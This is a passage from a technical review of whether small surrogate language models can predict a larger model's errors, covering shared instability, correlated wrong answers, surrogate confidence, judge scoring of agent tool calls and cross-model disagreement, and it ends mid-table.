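| Capital of Canada (Ottawa) | Toronto ×5 | Montreal ×3, Vancouver ×2 | Difficulty |
| Capital of Brazil (Brasília) | Brasília ×4, Rio de Janeiro ×1 | São Paulo ×4, Brasília ×1 | Instability |
| Capital of Turkey (Ankara) | Istanbul ×5 | Ankara ×4, Istanbul ×1 | Wrong answer |

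Neither model ever answers Ottawa to the question about Canada. A gives the same wrong answer every time, while B's answers vary and never match A's. On Brazil, the two models' answers vary equally, but A is usually right, B is usually wrong, and their wrong answers differ. On Turkey, A always answers Istanbul, which is wrong. B's answers vary but are usually right, and its wrong answers are also all Istanbul.

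If a surrogate wavers on the same questions as the target, it can spare the user from querying the target several times. But this only predicts the target's instability, which is a moderate sign of error. A surrogate that gets the same questions wrong as the target is more directly useful, provided the user can identify its errors without an answer key. When both models give the same wrong answers, the overlap is mostly a nuisance, because the surrogate will seem to confirm the target's mistakes.

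Any two models will coincide on some questions by luck, so the evidence has to come from many questions and a comparison with chance.

### Twenty runs on financing documents

Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, tested whether models waver on the same questions, using a benchmark called Probity. Its questions are about real American venture-financing documents, and a typical one asks what share of a company an investor owns after a funding round. Twelve model configurations answered each of 470 items (one question about one document) 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The wording of each item stayed the same, so the results may not hold when questions are reworded.

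Alam called an item unstable for a model if its 20 answers were not all the same after normalisation, so a single stray answer was enough. These are the counts for the 427 items left after Alam removed defective and ambiguous ones:

| Configuration | Unstable items | Accuracy of modal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 96.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 95.3% |
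| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 96.5% |
| Mistral Large | 12 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 96.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23 | 96.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29 | 96.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, QAT version | 132 | 66.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 162 | 63.1% |

(The last two rows are compressed versions of one model with a billion parameters. A few models have one or two items fewer because none of their answers were readable.)

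The ten larger models have nearly the same accuracy, but the least stable of them wavers on almost five times as many items as the most stable.

Alam tested whether the ten larger models waver on the same items, using a set of 425. Alam ranked each model's items by modal share, treating those with the lowest share as the least stable. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of models, Alam then counted how many of the first model's five least stable items were among the second model's ten least stable. Four of the models had fewer than ten unstable items, so their lists were shorter.

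On average, 18.7% of the five items carried over (95% interval 10.2% to 27.8%). A random list of ten of the 425 items would contain any given item about 2.4% of the time. Over all the pairs, there were 84 matches, 8.9 times the 9.4 expected by chance. This ratio stayed between 7.8 and 10.2 when any one model was left out.

If one large model wavers on an item, another is much more likely than usual to waver on it too. Still, two models' lists of their five least stable items typically share only one item, and in 39 of the 90 pairs they share none.

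The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because the rankings are noisy. A model that gives a stray answer to an item 5% of the time will give none in 36% of batches of 20 runs, so some items would drop off a model's list if Alam ran the test again. Probity also produces little instability. Across all twelve configurations, the answer was the same in all 20 runs for 91.3% of model-item pairs.

Answers were correct in all 20 runs for 86.0% of the combinations, so about 5.3% were stable errors. Even a perfect forecast of the target's instability would miss these errors.

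### Difficulty, servers and defective questions

Models might waver on the same questions simply because those questions are hard for all of them. To test this, Alam repeated the analysis within a group of items of similar accuracy and found that the overlap was still 5.6 times chance. This suggests that difficulty explains part of the overlap but not most of it. However, the group contains 407 of the 425 items, so the control mainly removes a few unusually hard ones. The group can still include both questions that every model always gets right and questions that are slightly tricky for all of them. Alam also concedes that Probity doesn't support the general claim that instability reflects more than difficulty.

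The way the models were served also made a difference. Alam accessed three of the ten through their developers' interfaces and the other seven through a commercial routing service.

| Pair | Ordered pairs | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Both direct | 6 | 0.567 |
| One direct, one routed | 42 | 0.167 |
| Both routed | 42 | 0.152 |

Two of the three direct models are DeepSeek's, but leaving out the pairs between them lowers the first figure only to 0.550. Alam suggests that some of the shared instability comes from infrastructure, not from the models. Alternatively, the router may add random variation of its own, for example by switching between servers, and so hide some of the overlap among routed models. That would fit the remaining direct pairs, which match Claude Haiku 4.5 with a DeepSeek model, because the two developers presumably don't share servers. Six pairs are too few to decide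 between these explanations. Under either one, if a surrogate runs on the user's own computer and the target is behind a provider's interface, some of the target's instability probably comes from the provider's system.

Defective questions made the models look more alike. Each Probity question comes with an excerpt from a longer filing, and some excerpts left out the evidence needed to answer. Alam's audit flagged 36 questions, including some whose answer had to be calculated from numbers in the excerpt. Models were unstable on the flagged questions 25.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the clean ones. Including the flagged questions raised mean transfer from 0.187 to 0.238, so they accounted for about a fifth of the apparent overlap.

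Missing evidence may not have caused the instability. For ten of the items, Alam cut a new excerpt of the same length that contained the evidence. Instability fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, a drop that could be due to chance and that missed Alam's preregistered target. A model can also give stable answers without the evidence. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions about a passage without showing it the passage. He asked each question 1,200 times with the options in random order, and on three of the nine the model picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

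### A limit set by the gap in capability

Alam's transfer test left out the two versions of Gemma 3 1B, the only really small models in the study, and the appendices report no transfer result for them either. The study therefore never directly tests transfer from a small surrogate to a larger model, though the counts of unstable items do set a limit on it.

Gemma 3 1B was unstable on 162 items, and the least stable large model on 29. Even if all 29 were among the 162, only 18% of the small model's unstable items would be unstable in the large one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which was unstable on six items, the most this share could be is about 4%. In general, if the surrogate is unstable on u_S questions and the target on u_T, then

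share of the surrogate's unstable questions that are also unstable in the target ≤ u_T / u_S

A user who takes the small model's instability as a warning about the large one will therefore get mostly false alarms, however closely the two are related. The small model's errors would also give mostly false alarms. Gemma 3 1B's modal answer was wrong on about 157 items and Mistral Large's on about 24, so Mistral Large could share at most 15% of the small model's errors.

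This limit applies to a yes-or-no warning, and a small model could still be useful. If every item that was unstable in MiniMax M2.5 were also unstable in Gemma 3 1B, the user could ignore the 62% of items on which Gemma was stable without missing any. The small model's yes-or-no flag would then predict instability in MiniMax M2.5 with an AUROC of 0.83. A graded score could do better if the small model's answers vary most on the few questions where the large model's answers are unstable.

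Small and large models do not always waver on the same questions. Alam's breakdown by topic includes eight items about capitalization tables, which list who owns how much of a company. Gemma 3 1B was unstable on all eight, and none of the ten larger models was unstable on any. On about 95 items about convertible instruments (investments that can later turn into shares), Gemma 3 1B was unstable on 30%, while six of the larger models were stable on every one. The small model's instability on these topics was therefore of little or no use for predicting where the large models would waver.

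### Giving the same wrong answer

There is much more evidence on whether models choose the same wrong answer, because researchers can calculate this from results that public leaderboards already store. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Both sets of results contain one answer per model to each of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with no reworded questions or repeated samples.

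For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. This measures whether models choose the same wrong answer, separately from how often they fail together. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

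More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a pair's agreement from the accuracy of both models and other features. Its coefficients imply the following rates for models from different companies, where "strong" means one standard deviation above the average accuracy and "weak" one below:

| Pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
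| Both strong | 74% | 45% |
| One strong, one weak | 58% | 38% |
| Both weak | 52% | 39% |
| Random choice | 33% | 13% |

(The Hugging Face column also assumes different architectures and average sizes.)

A small surrogate and a large target would usually fall in the second row. They share wrong answers less often than two strong models do, but still far more often than by chance. On the Hugging Face data, each standard deviation of difference in size lowered agreement by a further two points, while a shared base architecture raised it by about eight. A small model from the same family as the target might therefore share more of its mistakes.

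Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answers for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A user therefore can't assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes.

Bradley reached a similar conclusion from the recorded answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. For each pair of models, he measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both missed. He expressed this as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the rate expected from random choice. The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median 13.15. The agreement is therefore not luck, but it is not necessarily large, because z-scores grow with the number of shared errors. For ten-option questions, a z-score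 of 13 over the median pair's roughly 4,600 shared errors means that the wrong answers matched about 17% of the time instead of 11%. This is much weaker agreement than Kim and colleagues found on Hugging Face, where many of the models were adaptations of the same few open ones.

Bradley also grouped the models by the similarity of their errors, and the main split was between proprietary and open models. That is discouraging for using an open model to predict a closed one's errors, although he warns that the groups depend on the clustering method. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

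Faulty answer keys can inflate all these figures. On seven MMLU-Pro questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and for six of them the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When a key is wrong, two models that both find the true answer are counted as sharing an error. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so faulty keys account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Kim and colleagues found that agreement rises with accuracy, and faulty keys could explain some of that rise, though nobody has measured how much.

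### Measuring shared failure in one number

The measures so far ignore how often two models fail on the same question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combined this with the choice of wrong answer. They used resampling, with five answers to each question from 38 models on ten benchmarks. They then paired every answer from one model with every answer from the other and calculated

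CWA = (pairings in which both answers are wrong and the same) / (pairings in which at least one answer is wrong)

CWA stands for correlated wrong-answer agreement. For example, when asked five times for the capital of Australia, model A might answer Sydney three times and Canberra twice, while model B answers Sydney twice, Melbourne once and Canberra twice. Pairing each of A's answers with each of B's gives 25 pairs. Both answers are right in four pairs, and both are Sydney in six of the other 21, so CWA is 6/21, or 0.29. Kim and colleagues would count only the nine pairs in which both answers are wrong, which gives 6/9, or 0.67.

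As Tieman and Markou acknowledge, CWA combines how often two models fail on the same question with how often they choose the same wrong answer, so a low value could mean that either is rare. It also falls when one model is much more accurate than the other. If a small model is wrong 40% of the time and a large one 5%, CWA can't exceed 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, even if the small model repeats all of the large model's errors.

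Their correction for chance accounts for how often each model errs and how tempting the wrong answers are, which they estimated from the other 36 models' wrong answers. An error that nearly every model makes therefore adds little to a pair's corrected score, whereas Kim and colleagues, like Bradley, would count it as evidence of similarity. The uncorrected score is also relevant for choosing a surrogate, because the target also makes any error that every model makes.

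Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write more alike also fail together more often. To measure similarity in writing, they collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and checked how much better a compression program did on two models' replies together than separately, after allowing for the mix of characters. Text with similar patterns compresses better together. The corrected score for shared failure, where 0 is chance and 1 the maximum, averaged 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the fifth with the least similar. The link held on all ten benchmarks but was weak, with a partial rank correlation of −0.216 between difference in writing and shared failure. The method requires only text, so a user could compare several open models with a closed target, though whether that would pick out a better surrogate is untested.

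### Failing on the same questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions, using one prompt at temperature zero. The models all got the same 95 questions right and the same 5 wrong, and they split on the other 205. The paper attributes most failures to differences between particular models. But a weak and a strong model would split on many questions even if the order of difficulty were the same for both, because the weak one would miss easier questions too. Command R, the weakest model, got about 129 questions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, about 29, so Gemini could have missed at most 22% of the questions Command R missed.

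The paper also reports that models of similar ability gave similar answers, regardless of who made them. This doesn't show that strong models share errors, because the paper's measure of similarity includes correct answers, and two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on at least about 80% of the questions.

A majority vote of all fifteen models scored 84.3%, below Gemini's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When Gemini and the majority disagreed, Gemini was right more often.

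*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares the failures of twelve models on 1,145 trick questions. In the best-known example, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of questions both failed by the number at least one failed. This overlap was highest among the weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7, which did best, overlapped least with the others.

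Much of this pattern would appear even if the models failed independently. If two models fail with probabilities p and q, the expected overlap is

pq / (p + q − pq)

DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 failed to avoid the trap on 88% and 91% of the questions. If their failures were independent, their overlap would be 0.81. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 45%, so its expected overlap with MiniMax is 0.43. These figures are rough because the published rates for the different outcomes add up to more than 100%. To show that Claude fails on different questions from the other models, and not just on fewer questions, the researchers would have to compare each observed overlap with the value expected from the two models' failure rates.

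The choice of questions also makes models' failures more likely to overlap, because the researchers kept questions that had fooled a strong model during construction, and kept up to five versions of each scenario. Models probably share fewer failures on everyday questions.

### Predicting a large model's errors from a small one

A user could compare the surrogate's answer with the target's and suspect that the target is wrong when the two differ. Alternatively, the user could ignore the surrogate's answer and look for signs that the question is difficult for it, such as instability or low confidence. If the same questions are difficult for both models, the second method becomes more reliable but the first less so.

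Suppose a large model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, a small one gets 350 wrong, and they give the same answer half the time when both are wrong. Suppose also, generously, that the small model's signs of uncertainty identify its own errors perfectly. The table compares two extremes, one where the small model also misses every question the large model misses and one where the two models' errors are unrelated.

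| Method | Errors found, difficulty fully shared | Errors found, difficulty unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Flag questions where the answers differ | 25 of 50, with 325 flags | 41 of 50, with 374 flags |
| Flag questions where the small model struggles | 50 of 50, with 350 flags | 18 of 50, with 350 flags |

If exactly the same questions are difficult for both models, comparing their answers finds only half of the large model's errors, because the small model repeats the other half. Looking for signs of difficulty in the small model finds them all. If the models' errors are unrelated, comparing answers finds most of the errors, while looking for signs of difficulty does no better than picking 350 questions at random. Both methods raise many false alarms in either case, and at best one flagged question in seven is an error.

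The evidence suggests that real pairs of models lie between these extremes. Large models waver on some of the same questions, and most pairs of models share wrong answers more often than expected by chance. But a small model fails on many questions that a large one answers easily, and a strong and a weak model share fewer wrong answers than two strong ones. A surrogate closer to the target in ability would raise fewer false alarms and probably share more of the target's difficulties. It would also cost more to run and repeat more of the target's wrong answers, which would make comparing their answers less useful.

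None of these studies checked whether a small model's instability predicts a large model's errors, or whether models waver under the same rewordings. Alam has published all 112,800 responses, including those of Gemma 3 1B, so the first question can be tested with existing data. A researcher could rank the items by how much the small model wavered and count how many of each large model's errors are near the top.

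## Building an error predictor from a small open model

The cheapest way to use a surrogate is to write several variants of a question, put them to a small open model, and treat the question as risky if the model's answers disagree. The user can do this before paying for any calls to the target, and needs graded answers only to choose a cut-off.

This is the most direct form of the idea, but none of the studies in this section tested it on a closed model's errors.

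With an open model, the probabilities may be a better place to start than stability, because the user can read them directly. If Yang and colleagues' account is right, one run gives roughly the same information as an estimate from several rewordings. Stability may still add a little to those probabilities, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment measured stability and errors in the same model.

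### The surrogate's confidence in its own answer

The closest published test uses the small model's probability instead of its stability. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested this on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were not available at the time. The target model answered each multiple-choice question once. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered the same question, and the probability it gave to its own choice was used as the score for the target's answer. The main method involved no rewording or resampling.

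Llama 2 is not given GPT-4's answer, so its score would be the same whichever option GPT-4 picked. The score measures how hard the question is for Llama 2, and it can predict GPT-4's errors only if the same questions are hard for GPT-4.

Llama 2's probability beat GPT-4's own stated confidence on 9 of 12 sets of questions, and the best combination of the two reached an average AUC of 84.6%. That figure is easy to misread, because this AUC is not AUROC. Sort the answers from most to least confident, and let A(c) be the accuracy on the top share c. Then

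AUC = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. For example, suppose a model is certain of half its answers, all of them right, and less confident in the other half, of which half are right. Its accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of 50%, then falls to 75% at full coverage. Its AUC is 92%, but its AUROC is only 0.83.

Random scores give an AUC equal to the model's accuracy, which for GPT-4 was 73.5%. Even scores that rank every correct answer above every wrong one give an AUC below 100%, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. The maximum for a model with accuracy a is a(1 − ln a), which for GPT-4 averages about 95% over the twelve sets. GPT-4's results are therefore best read on a scale from 73.5% to about 95%.

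| Score for GPT-4's answers | AUC | AUROC | Calls to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.5% | 0.500 | 1 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 1 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 | 1 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 | 1 |
| Weighted average of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 | 1 |
| Stated confidence from five samples | 82.8% | 0.719 | 5 |
| Five-sample confidence averaged with Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.741 | 5 |

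Llama 2's probability had almost the same AUROC as GPT-4's stated confidence overall, but on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, its AUROC was about 0.54, close to guessing. Combining the two worked better than either alone, mainly because GPT-4's stated confidence is so coarse. It took only eight different values across all the questions and was exactly 0.9 on half of them. Llama 2's probabilities can rank those tied answers. Shrivastava and colleagues chose the weights for averaging the two scores based on performance on these same tasks, which slightly inflates the 83.4%, but using Llama 2 only to break ties requires no weights and did almost as well.

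The surrogate predicted errors less well for more accurate targets. Llama 2 answered 59% of the questions correctly, and its probability had an AUROC of 0.738 for its own errors. This fell to 0.708 for the errors of GPT-3.5 (58% correct), 0.671 for Claude v1.3 (66%) and 0.657 for GPT-4 (74%). Three targets are too few to establish a rule, but the decline is consistent with a gap in capability limiting how far two models find the same questions difficult. Llama 2 13B, a much smaller surrogate, answered only 47% of the questions correctly, but mixing its probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence still produced two thirds of the AUC gain achieved with the larger Llama.

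These closed targets date from 2023, and a 70-billion-parameter surrogate is small only by comparison with them. The experiment shows that confidence can transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one. Newer tests are needed to measure the size of the effect for current pairs of models.

### Scoring the target's answer

A surrogate that sees the target's answer can judge both the answer and the difficulty of the question. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) applies this to agents, which act by writing code or tool calls (structured commands, such as an instruction to refund an order). The surrogate gets the same conversation and list of tools as the agent, plus the command the agent proposes. The surrogate runs in parallel with the tool and needs no extra call to the target.

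They read the surrogate's opinion in several ways. The simplest is a verdict. The prompt asks whether the command is correct, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Another method, teacher forcing, feeds the agent's exact command through the surrogate and records how probable the surrogate finds each piece of it, given everything before. A third method corrects this for values that are probable in any command:

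request-PMI = log P(command | full context) − log P(command | context without the user's request)

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 80 dollars. The surrogate might give the currency "USD" a probability of 0.90 without the request and 0.95 with it, for a score of 0.05. The probability of the amount "80" might rise from 0.01 to 0.60 when the request is included, for a score of 4.1. If the agent had written "100" by mistake, the probability of that amount might fall from 0.03 to 0.02, for a score of −0.4.

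The main tests used surrogates with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the five targets, A1 and A2, are different sizes of a widely deployed closed model whose name and age the paper withholds. These are the AUROCs of Qwen3-32B's verdict on their actions:

| Test | Target | Surrogate's verdict | Target's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | A1 | 0.894 | 0.788 |
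| AppWorld | A2 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| BFCL, standard tasks (calling functions) | A1 | 0.733 | 0.703 |
| BFCL, standard tasks | A2 | 0.800 | 0.732 |
| BFCL, long context | A1 | 0.719 | 0.682 |
| BFCL, long context | A2 | 0.820 | 0.759 |

The surrogate's verdict was better in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Its advantage was 0.022 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043) in a pooled comparison over five sets of tasks. On database queries, the target's stated confidence was slightly better than Qwen3-32B's verdict (0.715 against 0.685).

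The comparison with resampling matters more here because it concerns stable errors. On xLAM, another set of function-calling tasks, 94–96% of A1's and A2's resampled commands were identical. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.57–0.62, while the surrogate's likelihood scores reached 0.72–0.77. Teacher forcing had an AUROC of 0.72 even on problems where all five samples agreed, so the surrogate could help separate consistently wrong commands from consistently right ones when resampling could not. With open targets whose answers varied more, resampling reached 0.76–0.81 and the surrogate had no clear advantage, though it was still cheaper.

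The gap was largest on difficult programming problems, where the verdict had an AUROC of 0.825 and A1's stated confidence had one of 0.598. But the surrogate in that test was a large open model, so the result is little evidence about small ones. The test also used only 139 solutions.

A 14-billion-parameter surrogate took 123–159 milliseconds to compute one score on a single graphics card, with about 1,500 tokens of context. Scoring is quick because the surrogate only reads the command, which takes much less time than writing it would.

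Zhao and colleagues also showed the score to A2 after each action and let it decide what to do next. On tasks in a command-line shell, its success rate rose from 40% to 52%. When A2 saw random numbers instead, the rate rose only to 44%, an increase that could be due to chance. On AppWorld, the real scores raised the success rate from 60% to 73%, but random numbers did just as well. Without the random numbers for comparison, the whole improvement on both sets of tasks would have seemed to come from the predictor.

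### Why a weaker model can judge an answer it could not produce

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633. Similarly, an agent making a tool call may have to choose among many functions and work out the arguments, while a reader can check the finished call by comparing it with the request line by line.

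If a question is hard for the surrogate, that is some evidence that it was hard for the target too, so the surrogate can help predict errors even if it can't determine whether the answer is right. In the test on GPT-4, Llama 2's probabilities provided only this evidence of difficulty.

Checking a factual answer may be no easier than producing one. The sentence "Rosalía released this EP in 2019" can't be verified from its wording alone, so a surrogate that lacks the fact can only estimate how plausible it sounds. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader can check from the request and the tool descriptions, and exclude cases that depend on outside facts.

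As an invented example, suppose the surrogate gives a high score when the target's answer matches its own, a low score when the two differ, and a middling score when it has no answer. If it has the right answer to half of the questions the target gets right and half of those the target gets wrong, and no answer to the rest, its AUROC is 0.875. But the questions the target gets wrong are probably hard for the surrogate too. If it has the right answer to only 20% of those, and still to half of the others, the AUROC drops to 0.80. If it also has the same wrong answer as the target on another 30% of the questions the target gets wrong, it gives those errors high scores and the AUROC drops to 0.65. Shared wrong answers do the most damage, and Kim and colleagues found that they are common among models.

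A likelihood score can also be misleading when a mistake is fluent. If a command usually contains a default value and the user asks for something unusual, the surrogate may assign a higher probability to the wrong command than to the right one. In some of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a higher teacher-forcing score was a sign of error, so they used graded examples to determine whether high values of each score indicated correct answers or errors before averaging the scores. A user who skips this step could accept the worst commands first.

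The verdict has different weaknesses. When a request left out a value that the command needed, the verdict's AUROC was only 0.517, compared with 0.573 for teacher forcing. The verdict also needed a more capable surrogate. When the right function was missing from the agent's list, its AUROC was 0.629 with a 32-billion-parameter surrogate and 0.509 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Surrogate size made almost no difference to teacher forcing, whose AUROC changed by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons. None of these methods can detect when the agent leaves out a necessary action, because there is no command to score.

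### A classifier trained on another model's replies

The next design goes back to answer stability, measured on the target itself. The small model's part is to provide the training data. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, combine rewording and resampling in five steps:

1. Sample five replies to the original prompt, using several decoding methods.
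2. Alter the prompt in four ways: translate it into French and back, reorder some of its sentences, repeat a sentence, or remove common words such as "the". Collect five replies for each kind of change.
3. For each group of five replies, count the different meanings and measure how many words the replies share.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these counts whether the model's answer is correct, using 1,000 questions with known answers.
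5. Apply the same formula to another model's replies.

When a question came with a passage of text, the changes applied only to the passage. An entailment model classified over 99% of the altered prompts in one dataset as following from the original.

The researchers fitted the formula on the replies of three open models and applied it to GPT-4:

| Questions | Formula fitted on GPT-4 | Formula fitted on an open model | Best score that needs no fitting |
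|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.94 |
| SQuAD | 0.91 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.86 |
| CoQA | 0.95 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.91 |
| Natural Questions | 0.93 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.90 |

The formula transfers well, losing at most three points. But an AUROC of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because scores that required no fitting, such as GPT-4's average stated confidence over several replies, were nearly as good on three of the four datasets (last column). The transferred formula added more than two points only on SQuAD.

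All these figures are much higher than the 0.6 to 0.8 found in most tests of stability, perhaps partly because of the grading. Pedapati and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the answer key passed a threshold, and one of their two measures of stability was also word overlap. A model that phrased the right answer differently each time could therefore look both unstable and wrong.

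Fitting the formula on the open model avoids 25,000 calls to GPT-4 for the 1,000 training questions. The user must still send GPT-4 all the altered prompts for every new question, which takes about 25 calls, though 15 worked nearly as well. The open model's answers to the training questions still need grading, but fewer questions may be enough, since the formula fitted on GPT-4 itself lost only two to four points with 250 questions.

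Which measurements were most useful depended more on the dataset than on the model. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage, the best predictor for all four models was how much their replies changed when sentences were reordered. On TriviaQA, it was how much replies to the unchanged prompt varied. This helps explain why a formula could transfer from one model to another, but suggests that it might not work on a different kind of question. The researchers expected transfer between kinds of questions to be harder and did not test it.

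### A model trained on graded answers

A language model can also learn to predict errors directly from the text of the answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that named the consistency hypothesis, trained such a predictor in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They collected eight open models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had another model grade them with the answer key. They then trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 graded answers from each of the eight. Each example contained the question, the name of the model that answered, its full answer, and a "yes" or "no" for whether the answer was right. To score a new answer, the trained predictor reads it once and outputs the probability of "yes".

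A predictor trained on answers from all eight models worked better than one trained only on the target's answers. The AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.890 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.811 to 0.865 for Gemma-3-27B, and the average gain across the eight targets was 0.041. The targets had up to 72 billion parameters, so a small model learned to predict the errors of much larger ones, at least when trained on many of their earlier answers.

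The predictor also did reasonably well on Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight models. Its calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own probabilities. Moving to new questions was harder, because although the MMLU-trained predictor ranked TriviaQA answers better than a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, its probabilities had to be corrected using 5% of that dataset.

Users who can't train a model can prompt one with graded examples instead. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B each new answer along with the five most similar graded examples, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.862 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 for Gemma-3-27B, up from 0.833 and 0.725 without the examples. This method still requires a searchable set of graded answers.

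Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own errors. They trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge their own and each other's answers. Qwen was better at judging both sets, probably because it could answer more of the questions itself. This supports using surrogates, since it means a predictor need not come from inside the target model. It also suggests that on factual questions, a judge's knowledge limits how well it can judge.

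A second comparison, in which the predictors were given only the question, is weaker evidence. Llama predicted whether its own answer would be correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama's answer would be correct with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. The predictors may have had similar accuracy only because both had learned almost nothing.

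All the target models in these tests were open. The method needs only the text of an answer, so it could work on a closed model. The user would have to either trust that a predictor trained on other models also works on the closed one, or pay for thousands of the closed model's answers and grade them.

### Comparing the target's answers with other models' answers

Someone without graded answers can let other models answer the question and see whether the target stands apart. This can catch a stable error that resampling misses, provided the other models don't repeat it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample replies to one unchanged prompt from the target and from several other models. They convert the replies into vectors and compare their meanings. Let s_self be the average similarity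 among the target's own replies and s_cross their average similarity to the other models' replies. Then

own variability = 1 − s_self

disagreement = s_self − s_cross

total uncertainty = own variability + disagreement = 1 − s_cross

If the target answers Sydney every time and the other models all answer Canberra, the target's variability is zero. With a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, disagreement and total uncertainty are both 1. The target's consistency cancels out of the total uncertainty, which is therefore the distance between the target's answers and those of the other models.

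In the main experiment, each of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served in turn as the target on ten kinds of task, with 100 prompts for each. Two replies from each of the five models gave a pooled AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for ten replies from the target alone. Disagreement between the models was most informative where the target's own replies varied least, which is where resampling the target is least useful.

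Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two closed models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, the AUROC rose from 0.59 with resampling to 0.70 with total uncertainty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to guessing. The evidence on small surrogates comes from tests on open target models. On TriviaQA, surrogates of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection for Qwen2.5-32B, and a single surrogate less than half the size of Mistral-7B improved it for Mistral-7B.

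A target that is much better than its surrogates will often disagree with them because it is right. On GSM8K's math problems, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models at 69%, while two others scored below 40%. For Llama, disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.346, so disagreeing with the group was a sign of a correct answer. Total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.626, worse than the 0.727 from resampling only Llama. A user with a small surrogate and a large closed target may have the same problem on hard questions.

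Disagreement is also a weak sign of error when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of an article can differ, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a disagreement over the facts. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method worked best on tasks such as translation and factual questions, where only the right answers resemble one another.

### The surrogate's internal values

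A surrogate computes internal values before it produces a probability for "yes", and a classifier can use those values instead of the probability. The user runs the surrogate on the question and the target's answer, records the internal values at the last word, and fits a logistic regression to graded examples. This needs one answer from the target for each question and doesn't change the surrogate, so it should take fewer resources than training a predictor as Xiao and colleagues did.

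None of the studies in this section reports results for this design on a closed target model. Tan and colleagues' classifier used internal values from the same model that gave the answers. The comparison between Qwen and Llama gives some reason to expect that another model's values would work too, because the models had no advantage in judging their own answers.

### The designs side by side

The extra calls in the table are those beyond the one that gives the user an answer.

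| Design | Study | Extra calls to the target | Graded answers needed | AUROC | Alternative in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's stability on the question | None here | 0 | None | Untested | – |
| Surrogate's confidence in its own answer | Shrivastava and colleagues | 0 | None | 0.66 (GPT-4) | 0.65, stated confidence |
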